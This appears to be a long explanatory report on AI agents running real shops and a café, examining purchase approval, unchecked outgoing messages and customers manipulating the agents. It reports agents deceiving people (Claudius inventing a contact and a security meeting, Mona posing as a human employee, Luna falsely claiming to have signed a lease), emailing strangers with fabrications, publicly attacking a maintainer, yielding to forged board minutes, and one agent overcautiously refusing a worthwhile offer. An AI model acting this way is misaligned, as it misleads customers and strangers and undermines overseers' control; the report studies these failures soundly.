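Business was worse in November, when most days brought fewer than ten purchases, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Spring sales averaged about $250 a day, so ten customers would each have to spend $25 to match them. At ten purchases a day and two napkins per purchase, the 6,000 napkins would last 300 days.

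The café was still open six months after its balance fell below $5,000. Tuutti doesn't say where the money to keep it open came from. If Andon Labs topped up the account, the original budget was never a firm limit on losses.

Both businesses also paid for tokens each time an agent read or wrote a message, a cost that purchase approval usually misses. Tuutti reports that on many days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue, and the boutique's sales were also far below its token bill. Refusing every order for candles would not reduce that bill, and might increase it if the agent wrote long messages arguing for them. A cap on an agent's total cost has to include its computing as well as its purchases.

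### Were the checks worth having?

The newsroom's losses were small for a newspaper, and the console went back to the seller. Fixed budgets probably did more than approval to keep losses down. A $1,000 budget limits the damage even when the approver is careless, as long as the account can't be overdrawn and nobody refills it. It also gives the operator time to notice a pattern of bad orders before the money runs out.

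Shop staff also help, though usually after the agent has spent the money. A clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignores Luna's instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended, according to an article quoted by Slashdot. Another employee told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" more than in a normal job. As far as the reports show, neither employee has formal power to approve Luna's orders.

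Approval is a weaker check when the approver has little reason to refuse. This can happen outside purchasing, as in the dismissal of the boutique worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*, Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to find the shop's attendance rules and consider whether the worker was still right for the job. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

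The staff may well have been right to approve the dismissal, but they had prompted the decision they reviewed, so their approval was hardly an independent check. Lukas Petersson said that the company could have intervened if Luna's decision had been illegal or unethical, and that this dismissal was justified. If the staff applied the same test to purchases, they would approve an order for too many candles, because overbuying is neither illegal nor unethical.

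Andon Labs also has a reason to let harmless mistakes through. It runs these businesses partly to find out what agents do, and it would learn less if its staff corrected every order. An owner who wanted only to make money might refuse more orders.

The operators have given rough counts of refusals only for Seymour Cash, which turned down about one in nine requests for leniency. Without similar figures for human approvers, we cannot tell whether they rarely refused because the requests were good or because they had stopped looking closely.

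Andon Labs' claim at Y Combinator that safety from humans in the loop is "a mirage" is too strong, since the company's own reviewer stopped the email to MIT. The unwanted purchases suggest only that an approver needs to know what the shop already has and what it can use. A price threshold also selects the wrong purchases for review. A $300 console can be returned, but a cheap live fish probably can't, so it is more important for someone to review the fish before Claudius buys it.

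## What happened when the agents' messages went out unchecked?

In most of these shops a person had to approve at least the larger purchases, but the agents could usually write to customers, suppliers and public offices without anyone reading the message first. An agent escalates mainly by sending threats, accusations or appeals to someone in authority, and purchase approval stops none of these messages. Claudius's emails to Anthropic's security team in 2025 could not leave the experiment, but later agents had working email and telephones, and they contacted people who had never agreed to take part.

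Purchases are easier to check than messages because an order has a price and a moment of payment, and a small shop places only a few a day. Anthropic could withhold a payment interface from Claudius in phase two, but it couldn't have withheld messaging, since answering customers was most of Claudius's job. A reviewer stopped one vending agent's email to MIT, but it's unclear from the published accounts how many other emails anyone read before they went out.

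### The blue blazer

The episode that most resembles a simulated meltdown began on 31 March 2025 with Sarah, a contact at Andon Labs whom Claudius had invented. After Claudius threatened to find other restocking services, the exchange went on overnight. Anthropic reports that Claudius, by then writing as though it were human, claimed to have signed its first contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon.

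The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel, and Claudius responded with alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius recovered by inventing an explanation after it worked out that the date was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting with security, which never happened, where someone told Claudius it had been modified to believe it was a person as an April Fools' joke. Claudius gave this explanation to baffled employees and went back to work.

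Like Claudius, the simulated agent that reported a $2 fee to the FBI started from a mistake about stock and ended up writing to an authority. It received only automatic reminders, whereas people answered Claudius throughout. Their answers don't seem to have calmed Claudius, which made its threat after the first correction and wrote to security after the second. This weakens the idea that one sentence from a person would have settled the simulated case, although nobody knows how Claudius would have behaved if the employees had said nothing.

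Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended. It admits that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive and that Claudius had discovered some of them. For example, Claudius's instructions described its Slack messages as email. Claudius's suspicion of Andon Labs may therefore have had some basis, even though Sarah did not exist.

### Who received Claudius's messages?

The security team can't have received Claudius's appeals by email, but its other messages reached people. An Andon Labs employee was part of the exchange in which Claudius threatened to change restocking services, and Anthropic employees read the promise about the blazer on Slack and later the story about the joke. All of them worked for one of the two companies running the trial and knew Claudius was an AI.

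With a working email account, Claudius would have sent the security team a batch of alarmed messages from inside the company's office, and someone would probably have had to investigate. Anthropic recognised that this behaviour could distress an agent's customers and coworkers. It also warned of knock-on effects if many businesses ran on similar models that tended to fail for the same reasons.

The fake email tool limited who could receive Claudius's alarmed emails, but it didn't make them any less alarmed. It was stricter than human review because a reviewer couldn't let an email through by mistake. But it was practical only because Andon Labs played the wholesaler. A shop that buys from real suppliers needs an agent that can write to them.

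### A shoplifting report

In phase two, an employee on Anthropic's education team told Claudius that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it didn't know who they were and had no way to trace them. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a security job at $10 an hour.

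Claudius's response to a few missing snacks was out of proportion, but it backed down quickly when a colleague objected to the job offer. Anthropic doesn't report that Claudius sent any demand for payment. Corrections didn't work as quickly in the blazer episode, when Claudius was running on an older model and the dispute was about what Claudius was rather than about a plan.

Neither idea involved buying anything, so the purchase gate didn't apply. The colleague could object because the conversation was visible to other employees. If Claudius had made the same offer in a private phone call, the employee would have had to spot the problem alone. An agent with access to customer records might also have guessed at a culprit and accused the wrong colleague, which would have been harder to take back than a job offer.

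### The café's suppliers, the police and the baristas

Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, wrote to people who had no connection with Andon Labs. For example, it sent suppliers "EMERGENCY" emails, often several after one mistake. Cancelling an order can be urgent, since a van may leave within hours. Repeating the plea is harder to justify, and a supplier who gets many such emails may stop taking them seriously. Andon Labs' account, as Willison quotes it, doesn't include the number of emails or the suppliers' reactions.

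A better check on purchases would have prevented some of these emails, but it would not have affected Mona's application to the police for outdoor seating. Mona submitted a sketch it had drawn of the street outside the café, though it had never seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. Human applicants send in bad drawings too, so the harm was probably small. But a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that police and permit staff, unlike suppliers, can't drop a bad client or charge for wasted time.

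Mona also arranged for a delivery at 5 a.m. on a Sunday. The driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes, Nextgov reports. A reviewer who knew the building might have caught this from the delivery time. Mona also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. No reviewer of outgoing messages could have caught that mistake, because Mona never sent the staff a message about the event.

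Sprudge's *They're Testing Out AI Middle Management At Coffee Shops*, which relays an Associated Press report, describes Mona, the AI the baristas work for, as often messaging them outside working hours and calls this "a workplace no-no in Sweden". Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that the barista Kajetan Grzelczak gets a good salary, but suggests that his right to disconnect from work is not being respected.

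These reports describe Mona when it ran on Google's Gemini. Grzelczak told Nextgov that after Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5, Mona began checking stock down to the last box and asking why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. He found the earlier version more relaxed. Nextgov doesn't mention whether the late messages continued. An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby helps with the till and technical problems, but she rarely visits, so the baristas deal with most of Mona's messages themselves.

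### Did job applicants know they were talking to an AI?

Luna, the boutique's agent, didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. According to bzh.life's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, one applicant apologised and said he couldn't see the interviewer's face because the camera was off. Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. An applicant who assumed the camera was broken and didn't mention it might have finished the interview without finding out.

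Applicants have reasons to care whether they are dealing with an AI, since they give a stranger their time and their work history. Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, told reporters he had been wary of AI scams, according to Moneywise. Andon Labs found a similar fault in its office agent, Bengt, which hired a man to assemble a gym without telling him that it was an AI.

The café handled disclosure better. Mona stated in the first line of the job advert that an AI was doing the hiring, and about 30 people still applied, some with doctorates, Nextgov reports. Grzelczak first thought the advert was a joke because it appeared on 1 April. His interviewer on Zoom was only a voice. This one advert doesn't show how many people disclosure puts off.

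Mona was honest in its job advert but less open elsewhere. According to e15's Czech report *Netradiční kavárna, kterou řídí umělá inteligence*, it sometimes presented itself as a human employee because it judged that its requests would then be more likely to succeed. It apologised when someone pointed this out. Mona therefore had a motive for hiding that it was an AI, whereas Luna may simply have failed to mention it.

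Luna's false claim to have signed the shop's lease reached the press. A reporter can check such a claim with Andon Labs before publishing it, but a job applicant on the phone can usually ask only the agent.

### A thank-you email to Rob Pike

AI Village, a separate experiment run by the non-profit Sage, had the same problem on a larger scale. Sage gives several agents computers, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike replied publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

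Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's public logs to reconstruct how the agent came to email Pike. The agent found Pike's address in the record of a change he had made to Go's code. It typed the address, the subject and six paragraphs of thanks over several short sessions, and sent the email about six minutes after the address first appeared in the log. Nobody had to approve the email. The agent had already written to two other well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, that morning.

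The email named the model that wrote it and carried a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. Pike had the disclosure that Luna's applicants lacked, but he still did not welcome the message, and part of his complaint was that an AI had written it.

The operators had seen something similar a month earlier. Willison quotes their November account, in which four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them containing errors or fabrications. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The one charity that replied, Heifer International, turned down the agents' benefits-screening tool in two messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the polite refusal as a sign that the charity had reviewed the tool.

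Willison faulted the operators for letting agents email strangers without human review. Agents will obviously make mistakes, he wrote, and he thought the operators were worrying about the wrong thing. In his view, taking up a stranger's time should "remain a uniquely human decision". He made the same argument about the Stockholm café in May 2026, when he called for people to stay in the loop for "outbound actions that affect other people". His concern was for people who had not opted into the experiment, including Mona's suppliers and the police, but not customers who visit the café to see an AI at work.

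### What AI Village changed

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, told Willison that the operators had changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email and had also sent the agents a message about it. They didn't introduce human review. Binksmith said that the agents were following the new rule so far. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but admitted that the operators should probably have made the change sooner. He explained that the agents had email accounts because the project tests how well they do real tasks, such as running a merchandise store.

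Willison at first thought this was a poor solution, because the operators could have switched off the agents' email accounts, but he then realised that an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could open a free account somewhere else. The operators therefore needed an instruction as well, even though a model can ignore instructions, which makes them less reliable than removing a tool.

The agents changed course. It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes an AI Village recap that describes "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" and complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov. The agents then started work on a platform where people could opt in to acts of kindness. The recap is the operators' own account, and the complaints and the new instruction came so close together that it's hard to know which had more effect.

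A rule about email also leaves other channels open. The blog AI Weirdness describes an agent that contributed code to an open-source project which didn't accept AI-generated code. After the project banned it, the agent published an angry blog post that named the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, and called him a prejudiced gatekeeper. Like Claudius's threat to its restockers, this was an escalation, but strangers could read the post and Shambaugh had to answer it.

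### Andon Labs' answer

One of Andon Labs' two defences of its experiments is that it protects the people who work in them. Lichtenberg reports that the company, not the AI, employs the staff at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the worker's pay, according to bzh.life. Lukas Petersson also said the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

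The other argument for the experiments is that somebody will eventually put AI in charge of workers, so it is better to find the problems first. Daily Sabah reports that Hanna Petersson told reporters Andon Labs wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people. In Nova News, she describes this as testing the arrangement "before that's the reality". The experiments have turned up failures that a business that doesn't publish its results might have kept quiet about, including Mona's impersonation of a human employee.

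Guaranteed pay protects the income of a barista who loses a shift, but it doesn't stop late messages from interrupting the barista's evening. It also does nothing for a supplier, a police officer or an applicant who doesn't get the job. The inspection is some evidence that the café treats its staff acceptably, but Lichtenberg doesn't report whether the inspectors considered Mona's late messages.

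The argument for finding failures early is stronger, but it is compatible with Willison's proposal. A reviewer who held back Mona's sketch would still have learned that Mona invents drawings of streets it hasn't seen, and the police would not have received the first version. Andon Labs would have missed only how the police reacted. It would lose more by reviewing messages to customers and staff, because their reactions are much of what it wants to study.

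Andon Labs seems to want a different solution in the long run. In its Y Combinator profile, the company proposes using AI control, a field of research into limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do. Such methods might eventually cost less than having people screen messages. But Mona's suppliers and the police were already dealing with the agent without them.

### What would review cost?

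Reading every message would take a lot of time in a busy shop. In a hypothetical shop where an agent sends 300 messages a day, a reviewer who spends half a minute on each would need two and a half hours. If only 15 of those messages went to people outside the shop, reviewing just those would take seven and a half minutes. In practice, though, most of a shopkeeper agent's messages probably go to customers and staff.

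AI Village's figures allow a rougher but more realistic estimate. At a minute each, 300 emails would have taken a reviewer five hours over two weeks, or about 21 minutes a day. If 36 of them reached someone who spent a minute reading, the recipients lost 36 minutes in total. On these assumptions, review would have used over eight times as much human time as it saved, which supports Binksmith's view that the emails wasted little time. But it also matters whose time is used, because the recipients, unlike the operators, didn't choose to take part in the experiment. A wrong email can also take far more than the minute needed to read it, as when an official has to return an application and assess it again.

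Review also causes delays. Claudius's customers in the newsroom sometimes got a reply within a minute, and they would have noticed if a person had to approve each one first. A supplier may ship an unwanted order while the cancellation email waits for review. A simpler check than human review could be enough for several kinds of message. The table lists some possible checks, though none of the operators has reported testing this combination.

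| Message | Who receives it | A check that might suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a customer's question | Someone who chose to use the shop | Staff read a sample afterwards |
| Cancellation of an order | A supplier | Software sends one email and blocks repeats until the supplier replies |
| Slack message to staff at night | An employee | Software holds it until the next shift |
| Job interview | An applicant | A recorded opening states that the interviewer is an AI |
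| Permit application | An official | A person who knows the premises reads it first |
| Unsolicited email | A stranger | A person reads it first |

A second AI could decide which messages a person needs to see, but if it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, it might have the same blind spots, as Seymour Cash and Claudius did. A reviewer also can't approve a phone call one sentence at a time. Luna hired its staff by talking to them, and Mona interviewed Grzelczak for half an hour. In calls like these, a person could approve the opening statement in advance or listen in and interrupt, but the agent would still say most things without anyone checking them first.

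## Could customers talk the agents out of their checks?

Customers twice changed who was in charge of Claudius, the vending agent, by posting messages in Slack. An Anthropic employee briefly became its chief executive, and a Wall Street Journal reporter got Seymour Cash, Claudius's AI manager, to accept that a board had suspended it. The agents at the Journal said they suspected fraud but still gave in, so an agent that is better at spotting lies won't necessarily be harder to persuade.

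### The newsroom coup

Journalists had already talked Claudius into giving goods away in the first version of the newsroom trial, when it had no manager. According to The Wall Street Journal, the investigations reporter Katherine Long exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius over several hours, and it then announced two hours of free goods for the following Monday. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius it was breaking a company rule and had to stop charging. The rule didn't exist, but Claudius set every price to zero.

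In the second version, Cash ended the free promotion and wrote that it would wait for sales and watch the revenue. Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special requests. The columnist Joanna Stern writes that this worked "for a while", which can't have been much more than two weeks.

Long then produced two fake documents. One described the shop as a public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders, whose purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff. The other was a set of notes from a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Stern thought it was obvious that an AI had written the notes.

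Claudius told Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and called them "a fraud attempt to usurp your authority". Cash told Claudius to ask Long for on-record confirmation of the meeting from one of four named colleagues, and to expose the notes publicly if she couldn't get it. Cash wrote that its authority as CEO stood "until proven otherwise" and told Claudius to ignore any orders based on the notes until a board member had verified them.

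That reply would be hard to fault if it came from a human manager. But the two agents kept talking, and Cash eventually accepted the board's decision and made everything free again. Stern doesn't reproduce the rest of their conversation or say whether any of the four colleagues confirmed the meeting, so we can't tell whether somebody vouched for the notes or which agent changed its mind first. A reprint in To Vima also omits the agents' objections, so its readers could easily conclude that the agents accepted the forgery without question.

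Andon Labs has seen another model notice a problem and go ahead anyway. The company also runs radio stations with AI presenters, and a listener asked its Gemini presenter for a song closely associated with Nazi marches. Gemini played it. In his 2026 conference talk, Petersson said the company replayed the request to several models, and Gemini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the song had historical baggage and required great care, then played it. Here the request was ordinary and nobody had disputed the presenter's authority, but in both cases someone who read only the start of the model's reasoning would have expected it to refuse.

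### Whom could Cash have asked?

Cash was right to ask for confirmation, but it asked the wrong people. The forged notes named people in the Slack channel as board members, and the four people Cash asked were presumably among them. If so, the only evidence that they had any say over the shop was the notes they were supposed to verify. One was Stern, and another, called Rob, may well have been the Rob Barry who had invented a company rule to get free snacks. Any of them could have confirmed the meeting as part of the game.

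The machine was on loan from Anthropic, and Andon Labs had set it up and could switch it off. A board of journalists had no power to suspend the machine's manager, however genuine the board's paperwork looked. Andon Labs could have settled the question with one message, if the agents received it through a channel where reporters couldn't post. Stern doesn't mention either agent trying to contact Andon Labs, or say whether they could.

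Cash's plan to accuse Long publicly was a fairly proportionate response to a forged document, though it might look like escalation to someone who saw only the tone of the messages. If Cash had stuck to the plan, the shop would have kept charging for its goods.

### The vote for a manager's name

The dispute at Anthropic happened before Cash started work. The founders had decided to give Claudius an AI manager but had no name for it, so they asked Claudius to hold a staff vote on one. By the end of the vote, Claudius believed that an employee had won the manager's job.

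Anthropic and the founders, who told the story to Latent Space, give different versions of how this happened.

| | Anthropic's account | The founders' account |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful votes | An employee said their whole part of the company had voted for the name "Big Dawg" | An employee said every Apple employee had voted for "Jimmy Apples", which added 164,000 votes |
| How a vote on a name became a vote on a job | Claudius seemed to confuse naming the CEO with choosing one | An employee convinced Claudius that the vote was about who should be CEO |
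| Why the employee won | An employee proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir | The employee got his friends to vote for him |
| How it ended | The overseers took control back | The employee resigned the next day |
| Where Cash came from | The overseers had already chosen it for the role | Petersson couldn't remember |

Some of these differences may be only apparent. Claudius could have accepted two sets of doubtful votes, and the employee could have resigned because the overseers asked him to. The two explanations of the central mistake are harder to reconcile. If Claudius confused a name with a job on its own, clearer instructions for the vote might have prevented the problem. But an employee who talked Claudius into it could probably have reinterpreted clearer instructions too.

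Anthropic's account is somewhat more reliable on the order of events, because it was published in December 2025, while Petersson was speaking from memory in 2026 and admitted to a gap in it. Petersson said the thread ran to hundreds of messages, and neither company has published it.

In both accounts, Claudius counted votes without evidence that anyone had cast them. It took one person's word for the votes of an entire department, or of a company with no connection to the shop. Petersson recalls that Claudius called the result from Apple "revolutionary for democracy". At some point in phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for creating Google forms, which can limit each signed-in person to one response. Neither account mentions a form, and Claudius may not have had the tool yet.

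Neither company reports any decisions by the human chief executive during his short time in charge. The episode probably did the shop no harm, but it shows that Claudius would accept a new boss without checking with the people who had set it up.

### Authority that exists only as text

An agent's instructions, its manager's orders and a customer's forged minutes all reach the model as text in its context window. Developers train models to give an operator's instructions more weight than a customer's claims, but the model still has to decide how the texts fit together. Long couldn't delete the instruction that made Cash the chief executive, but she could add a later document saying the board had suspended Cash, and an agent might treat this as an update to the instruction instead of a contradiction of it.

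Customers at Anthropic used the same weakness for smaller pranks. Some employees convinced Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off, in effect giving it a standing rule without access to its instructions. Others tried to buy gold bars below market price, though Anthropic doesn't say whether any succeeded.

A manager agent should make customers' task harder by giving them another agent to persuade. Claudius did consult Cash, and Cash did delay the reporters. But Cash's rank consisted of statements in the two agents' instructions and messages, so a customer who cast doubt on those statements could get around the manager without winning an argument about prices. In the newsroom, Claudius's prices went automatically to the touch screen where customers paid, so once the agents accepted the notes, the reporters could get free snacks without any further check.

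Authority held outside the conversation doesn't depend on what the agents believe. Anthropic's overseers could install Cash after the disputed vote, whatever Claudius thought, because they controlled the software that ran both agents. A checkout system could refuse any price below cost until a person signed in and changed the minimum. Even if Long had convinced Claudius and Cash that the board had abolished prices, the machine would still have charged for a can of soda. She could then have shown her forged minutes to the person who could change the minimum. People fall for forgeries too, but that person could have called Anthropic to check, and wouldn't have spent hours arguing with another copy of the same model.

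### Why did the agents yield?

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window filled up. As instructions, conversations and history accumulated, the model would have lost track of its goals and rules more easily. The trial gives this explanation some support. Claudius became easier to persuade once the larger group of journalists could write to it. Long's first success took more than 140 messages, and Cash gave in to her second attempt only after more discussion with Claudius. Petersson gave a similar explanation for Cash's everyday leniency.

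However, a larger group also brings more ideas and persistence, so the agents might have yielded even with plenty of room in their context windows. Because Cash reversed itself so quickly, its order to reject the notes was probably among the most recent text in its window. An agent that runs out of room normally loses the oldest text first, so Cash is unlikely to have forgotten the order. More plausibly, the order was still there but carried less weight as the agents wrote more about the supposed board. Stern doesn't report how full either agent's window was. If Long had posted the same notes on Cash's first morning, the result would have helped to separate the two possibilities.

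Weaker safeguards may also have contributed. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the trial's model had fewer guardrails than the public one, but didn't specify which were missing, and nobody has reported running the public version in the same newsroom. Safeguards that block dangerous requests might not have helped, since asking for a free bag of crisps isn't dangerous. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, because it implies that paying customers get a more robust product.

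Graham added that earlier models would have done far worse. The newsroom is weak evidence for this, because the older and newer models both eventually gave everything away. Long needed forged corporate documents the second time, and the agents recognised them as probable forgeries, which the older model might not have done. But she also had a week of practice by then, and the older model never saw the notes.

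### A 99% discount, then no free coffee

When the agent Mona was running on Gemini, a customer at the café in Stockholm asked it for a 99% discount, and it cheerfully agreed. In his talk, Petersson didn't say whether a barista honoured the discount at the till. He cited the incident as one reason Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Unlike the reporters in the newsroom, this customer doesn't seem to have claimed any authority or produced any evidence. Mona only had to check whether the café could afford to sell at that price. The incident also weakens the idea that a full context window or missing safeguards at Anthropic explain most of these failures, because another company's model gave nearly everything away after what looks like a single question. However, Mona's context window may also have been full.

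Petersson said that Mona was much harder to manipulate on GPT. That fits the barista's impression, reported by Nextgov, that the earlier version was more relaxed. It also fits the replays of the radio request, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash played the song in about half of 25 attempts and GPT-5.5 refused every time. But refusing an offensive song is different from refusing a discount, and Petersson gave no count of discounts before and after the change.

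The GPT version may have been too strict. An influencer offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in exchange for something free, and Mona refused. Petersson thought the offer looked worth taking, and speculated that OpenAI's training against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) had made the model overcautious.

Suppose the free item was a coffee that cost the café $1 to make, and each new customer brought in $3 more than their order cost to make. One extra visitor from the 17,000 followers would have more than paid for it. The café could have used the publicity, since Tuutti found that it made few sales in November. But the followers might have been fake or lived abroad, and the influencer might have taken the coffee and posted nothing.

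Mona could have looked up the account or offered the coffee after the post appeared, but Petersson doesn't mention it doing either. An agent that refuses every unusual request is safe from forged minutes and invented votes, but it is no better than Claudius was at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

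## How fairly can the real shops be compared with the simulated ones?

Comparing a real shop with its own earlier record or with simulated shops doesn't isolate the effect of a manager agent or an approval gate. Anthropic changed most of Claudius's setup in the same months it added the checks, so the shop's earlier record is a poor baseline. The simulated shops had no supervision, but they also had no human customers, and some recent models detect that their customers aren't real. Andon Labs has begun to copy its real deployments and continue them in simulation, which could allow a fairer test.

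### What else changed in phase two

Anthropic kept revising the setup during phase two. The table lists the main changes other than the checks, and how each could have made the shop look better without any help from Seymour Cash, the manager agent. The effects on escalation are guesses, since Anthropic didn't measure the changes separately.

| Change | How it could have helped the business | Likely effect on escalation |
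|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, in place of 3.7 | Newer models keep track of long tasks better | Lower, as in the unsupervised simulations |
| Customer records | Claudius could look up customers, suppliers and orders | Lower, if it invented fewer facts |
| Visible purchase costs | Claudius could see when a price was below cost | Little |
| Better search | Quotes came closer to real prices and delivery dates | Lower, if fewer broken promises led to disputes |
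| New prompts | Claudius gave fewer unwise discounts | Lower, since prompts also stopped Cash's overnight talk |
| New sites | New customers had less practice at manipulating Claudius | Unclear |
| Customers tired of haggling | Fewer people asked for discounts | Lower, if fewer people provoked the agent |

An ordinary tool such as customer records could make an agent calmer. The blazer episode of phase one began when Claudius mentioned a restocking contact who didn't exist. With a list of the people it dealt with, Claudius might have checked the name and avoided the argument that followed. Someone comparing the two phases would see a calmer agent and might credit its new manager rather than the records.

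Customers tiring of asking could account for the whole fall in discounts. For example, if employees' requests fell from 100 a week to 20 and Claudius kept granting half of them, the number of discounts would fall from 50 to 10. That is an 80% drop, about what Anthropic reported after Cash arrived, even though Claudius would be as lenient as before.

Anthropic adds that the employees stopped pressing for deals largely because they had moved on to other tricks. If some of those tricks involved refunds or store credit, the customers' change in tactics might explain part of the shift from discounts to refunds. That part would have happened without a manager, even though it would look like displacement caused by one.

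The new sites also make the profit figures harder to interpret. Anthropic's profit chart combines all locations, so a good week in New York could hide a bad one in San Francisco.

An operator with several machines could separate these effects by adding a manager at some sites but not others. Andon Labs' network came close to this in August 2025, when only one of its seven machines had a manager agent. But they ran on six different models and served different companies, so a difference between sites could easily have come from something other than the manager.

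### The café's change of model

The Stockholm café looks simpler to compare, because the business stayed in the same place while its model changed. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro until about the start of June 2026, when Andon Labs switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Under Gemini, Mona spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000 in sales. A chart in Petersson's 2026 talk puts the loss under Gemini at nearly $6,000, excluding fixed costs, and shows a modest improvement under GPT by the end of June.

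Petersson said GPT seemed to be doing better, but that the environment was too messy to be sure. Gemini was running the café when it launched and newspapers were writing about it. According to AFP's *An experimental cafe run by AI opens in Stockholm*, between 50 and 80 curious customers came each day in the first week. By November, Tuutti found fewer than ten purchases on most days.

The publicity could have made Gemini look better or worse. It brought in sales that GPT had no chance to make. It also made demand hard to predict, and a manager who buys bread for 80 people but serves 50 will waste much of it.

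The chart also begins on 19 March, about a month before the café opened. During that month Gemini could spend money but had nobody to sell to, whereas GPT took over a business that already had customers, permits and suppliers. GPT also inherited whatever Gemini had bought but not used. If $2,000 worth of supplies remained at the handover, their full cost would count against Gemini in the chart, and GPT would use them for free.

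GPT may have saved money by buying too little. When Nextgov visited in June, after the switch, Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns and most of the menu was unavailable. The accounts show the savings from skipped orders immediately, but any sales lost because customers left hungry and never returned would appear only later.

Even the size of the loss depends on which costs one includes. A screen in the café showed its balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor to 18,486, a loss of about $26,000 at the exchange rate Nextgov used. This is more than four times the loss on Petersson's chart, probably mostly because he excluded fixed costs. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, blamed needless supplies for using up over three-quarters of the budget, but Brooks reported that much of the money went on setup costs.

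According to Petersson, when Andon Labs asked GPT to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that the café sold nothing at other times. The café had never been open at other times. Crediting Cash with the fall in discounts has a similar problem, because nobody observed Claudius trading without a manager in those months.

### What people add to a shop

The simulated shops show how agents behave without a manager, but they differ from the real ones in more than supervision. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson said the biggest difference was that human customers could talk to the agent, which "created all of these strange scenarios". In one, a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Scottish soft drinks that cost $15, and Claudius declined.

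Claudius had much the same job in the real shop as in Vending-Bench, so the instructions probably didn't cause the difference in results. PYMNTS quotes the real shop's prompt, which included instructions to make a profit and a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. PYMNTS's comparison has another weakness, though, because it compares simulated results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a real shop run on Sonnet 3.7.

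Backlund told Latent Space that humans are "out of distribution", meaning that they behave unlike anything the simulation had prepared the agent for. The real shops' customers weren't typical humans either. Andon Labs reported that on most days people made several attempts to fool or jailbreak the agent at each site. The first Vending-Bench used a formula to simulate customers, so its agents faced no such attempts from them.

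More contact with people could push escalation in either direction, as could the pace of a real shop.

| In a real shop | How it could raise escalation | How it could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers bargain and joke | They contradict the agent or give it false information | Some ask whether its plan makes sense |
| Staff correct mistakes | The agent may argue with them | A false belief about stock can end within minutes |
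| Someone answers alarmed messages | Each reply gives the agent something new to dispute | The agent has an answer to act on |
| People take time to act | The agent may treat a slow refund as a crisis | The operator has time to step in |
| Nights are quiet | Two agents can talk for hours without interruption | An agent on its own may have nothing to react to |

Corrections from staff probably matter most, because several of the worst simulated breakdowns began with a mistaken belief about a delivery. At the café, Mona gave up its plan for the eggs after the baristas explained the problem. Nextgov reports that it also agreed to stop making sandwiches in advance after the barista Kajetan Grzelczak pointed out that they were spoiling before anyone bought them. Correction doesn't always help, since Claudius argued when people corrected it about Sarah, its invented contact. But a simulated agent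 that misread a delivery date had nobody to correct it. The early simulations therefore probably exaggerate how often an agent in a real shop would break down, even one with no manager or approval gate.

A simulated agent could skip to the next morning, but an agent in a real shop has to wait for suppliers or staff in real time. Cash and Claudius spent some of their quiet hours talking about eternal transcendence.

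People also stop failures early. The program kept prompting the simulated agent that wrote to the FBI, so it went on for hundreds of messages after it had stopped doing useful work. In an office, somebody would have restarted it or changed its instructions. A real shop could therefore have many episodes that begin like meltdowns but never develop into full ones. Counting those beginnings would make the comparison fairer, but someone would have to read all the logs.

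Staff can hide an agent's failures by putting up with them or paying for them. AFP reports that Mona forgot Grzelczak's holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases with his own money. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AFP that Mona had chosen a good salary and that the company would have stepped in otherwise. A simulated business has no such protection, so the same bad decision can do more damage to its results.

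### When the agent thinks its customers aren't real

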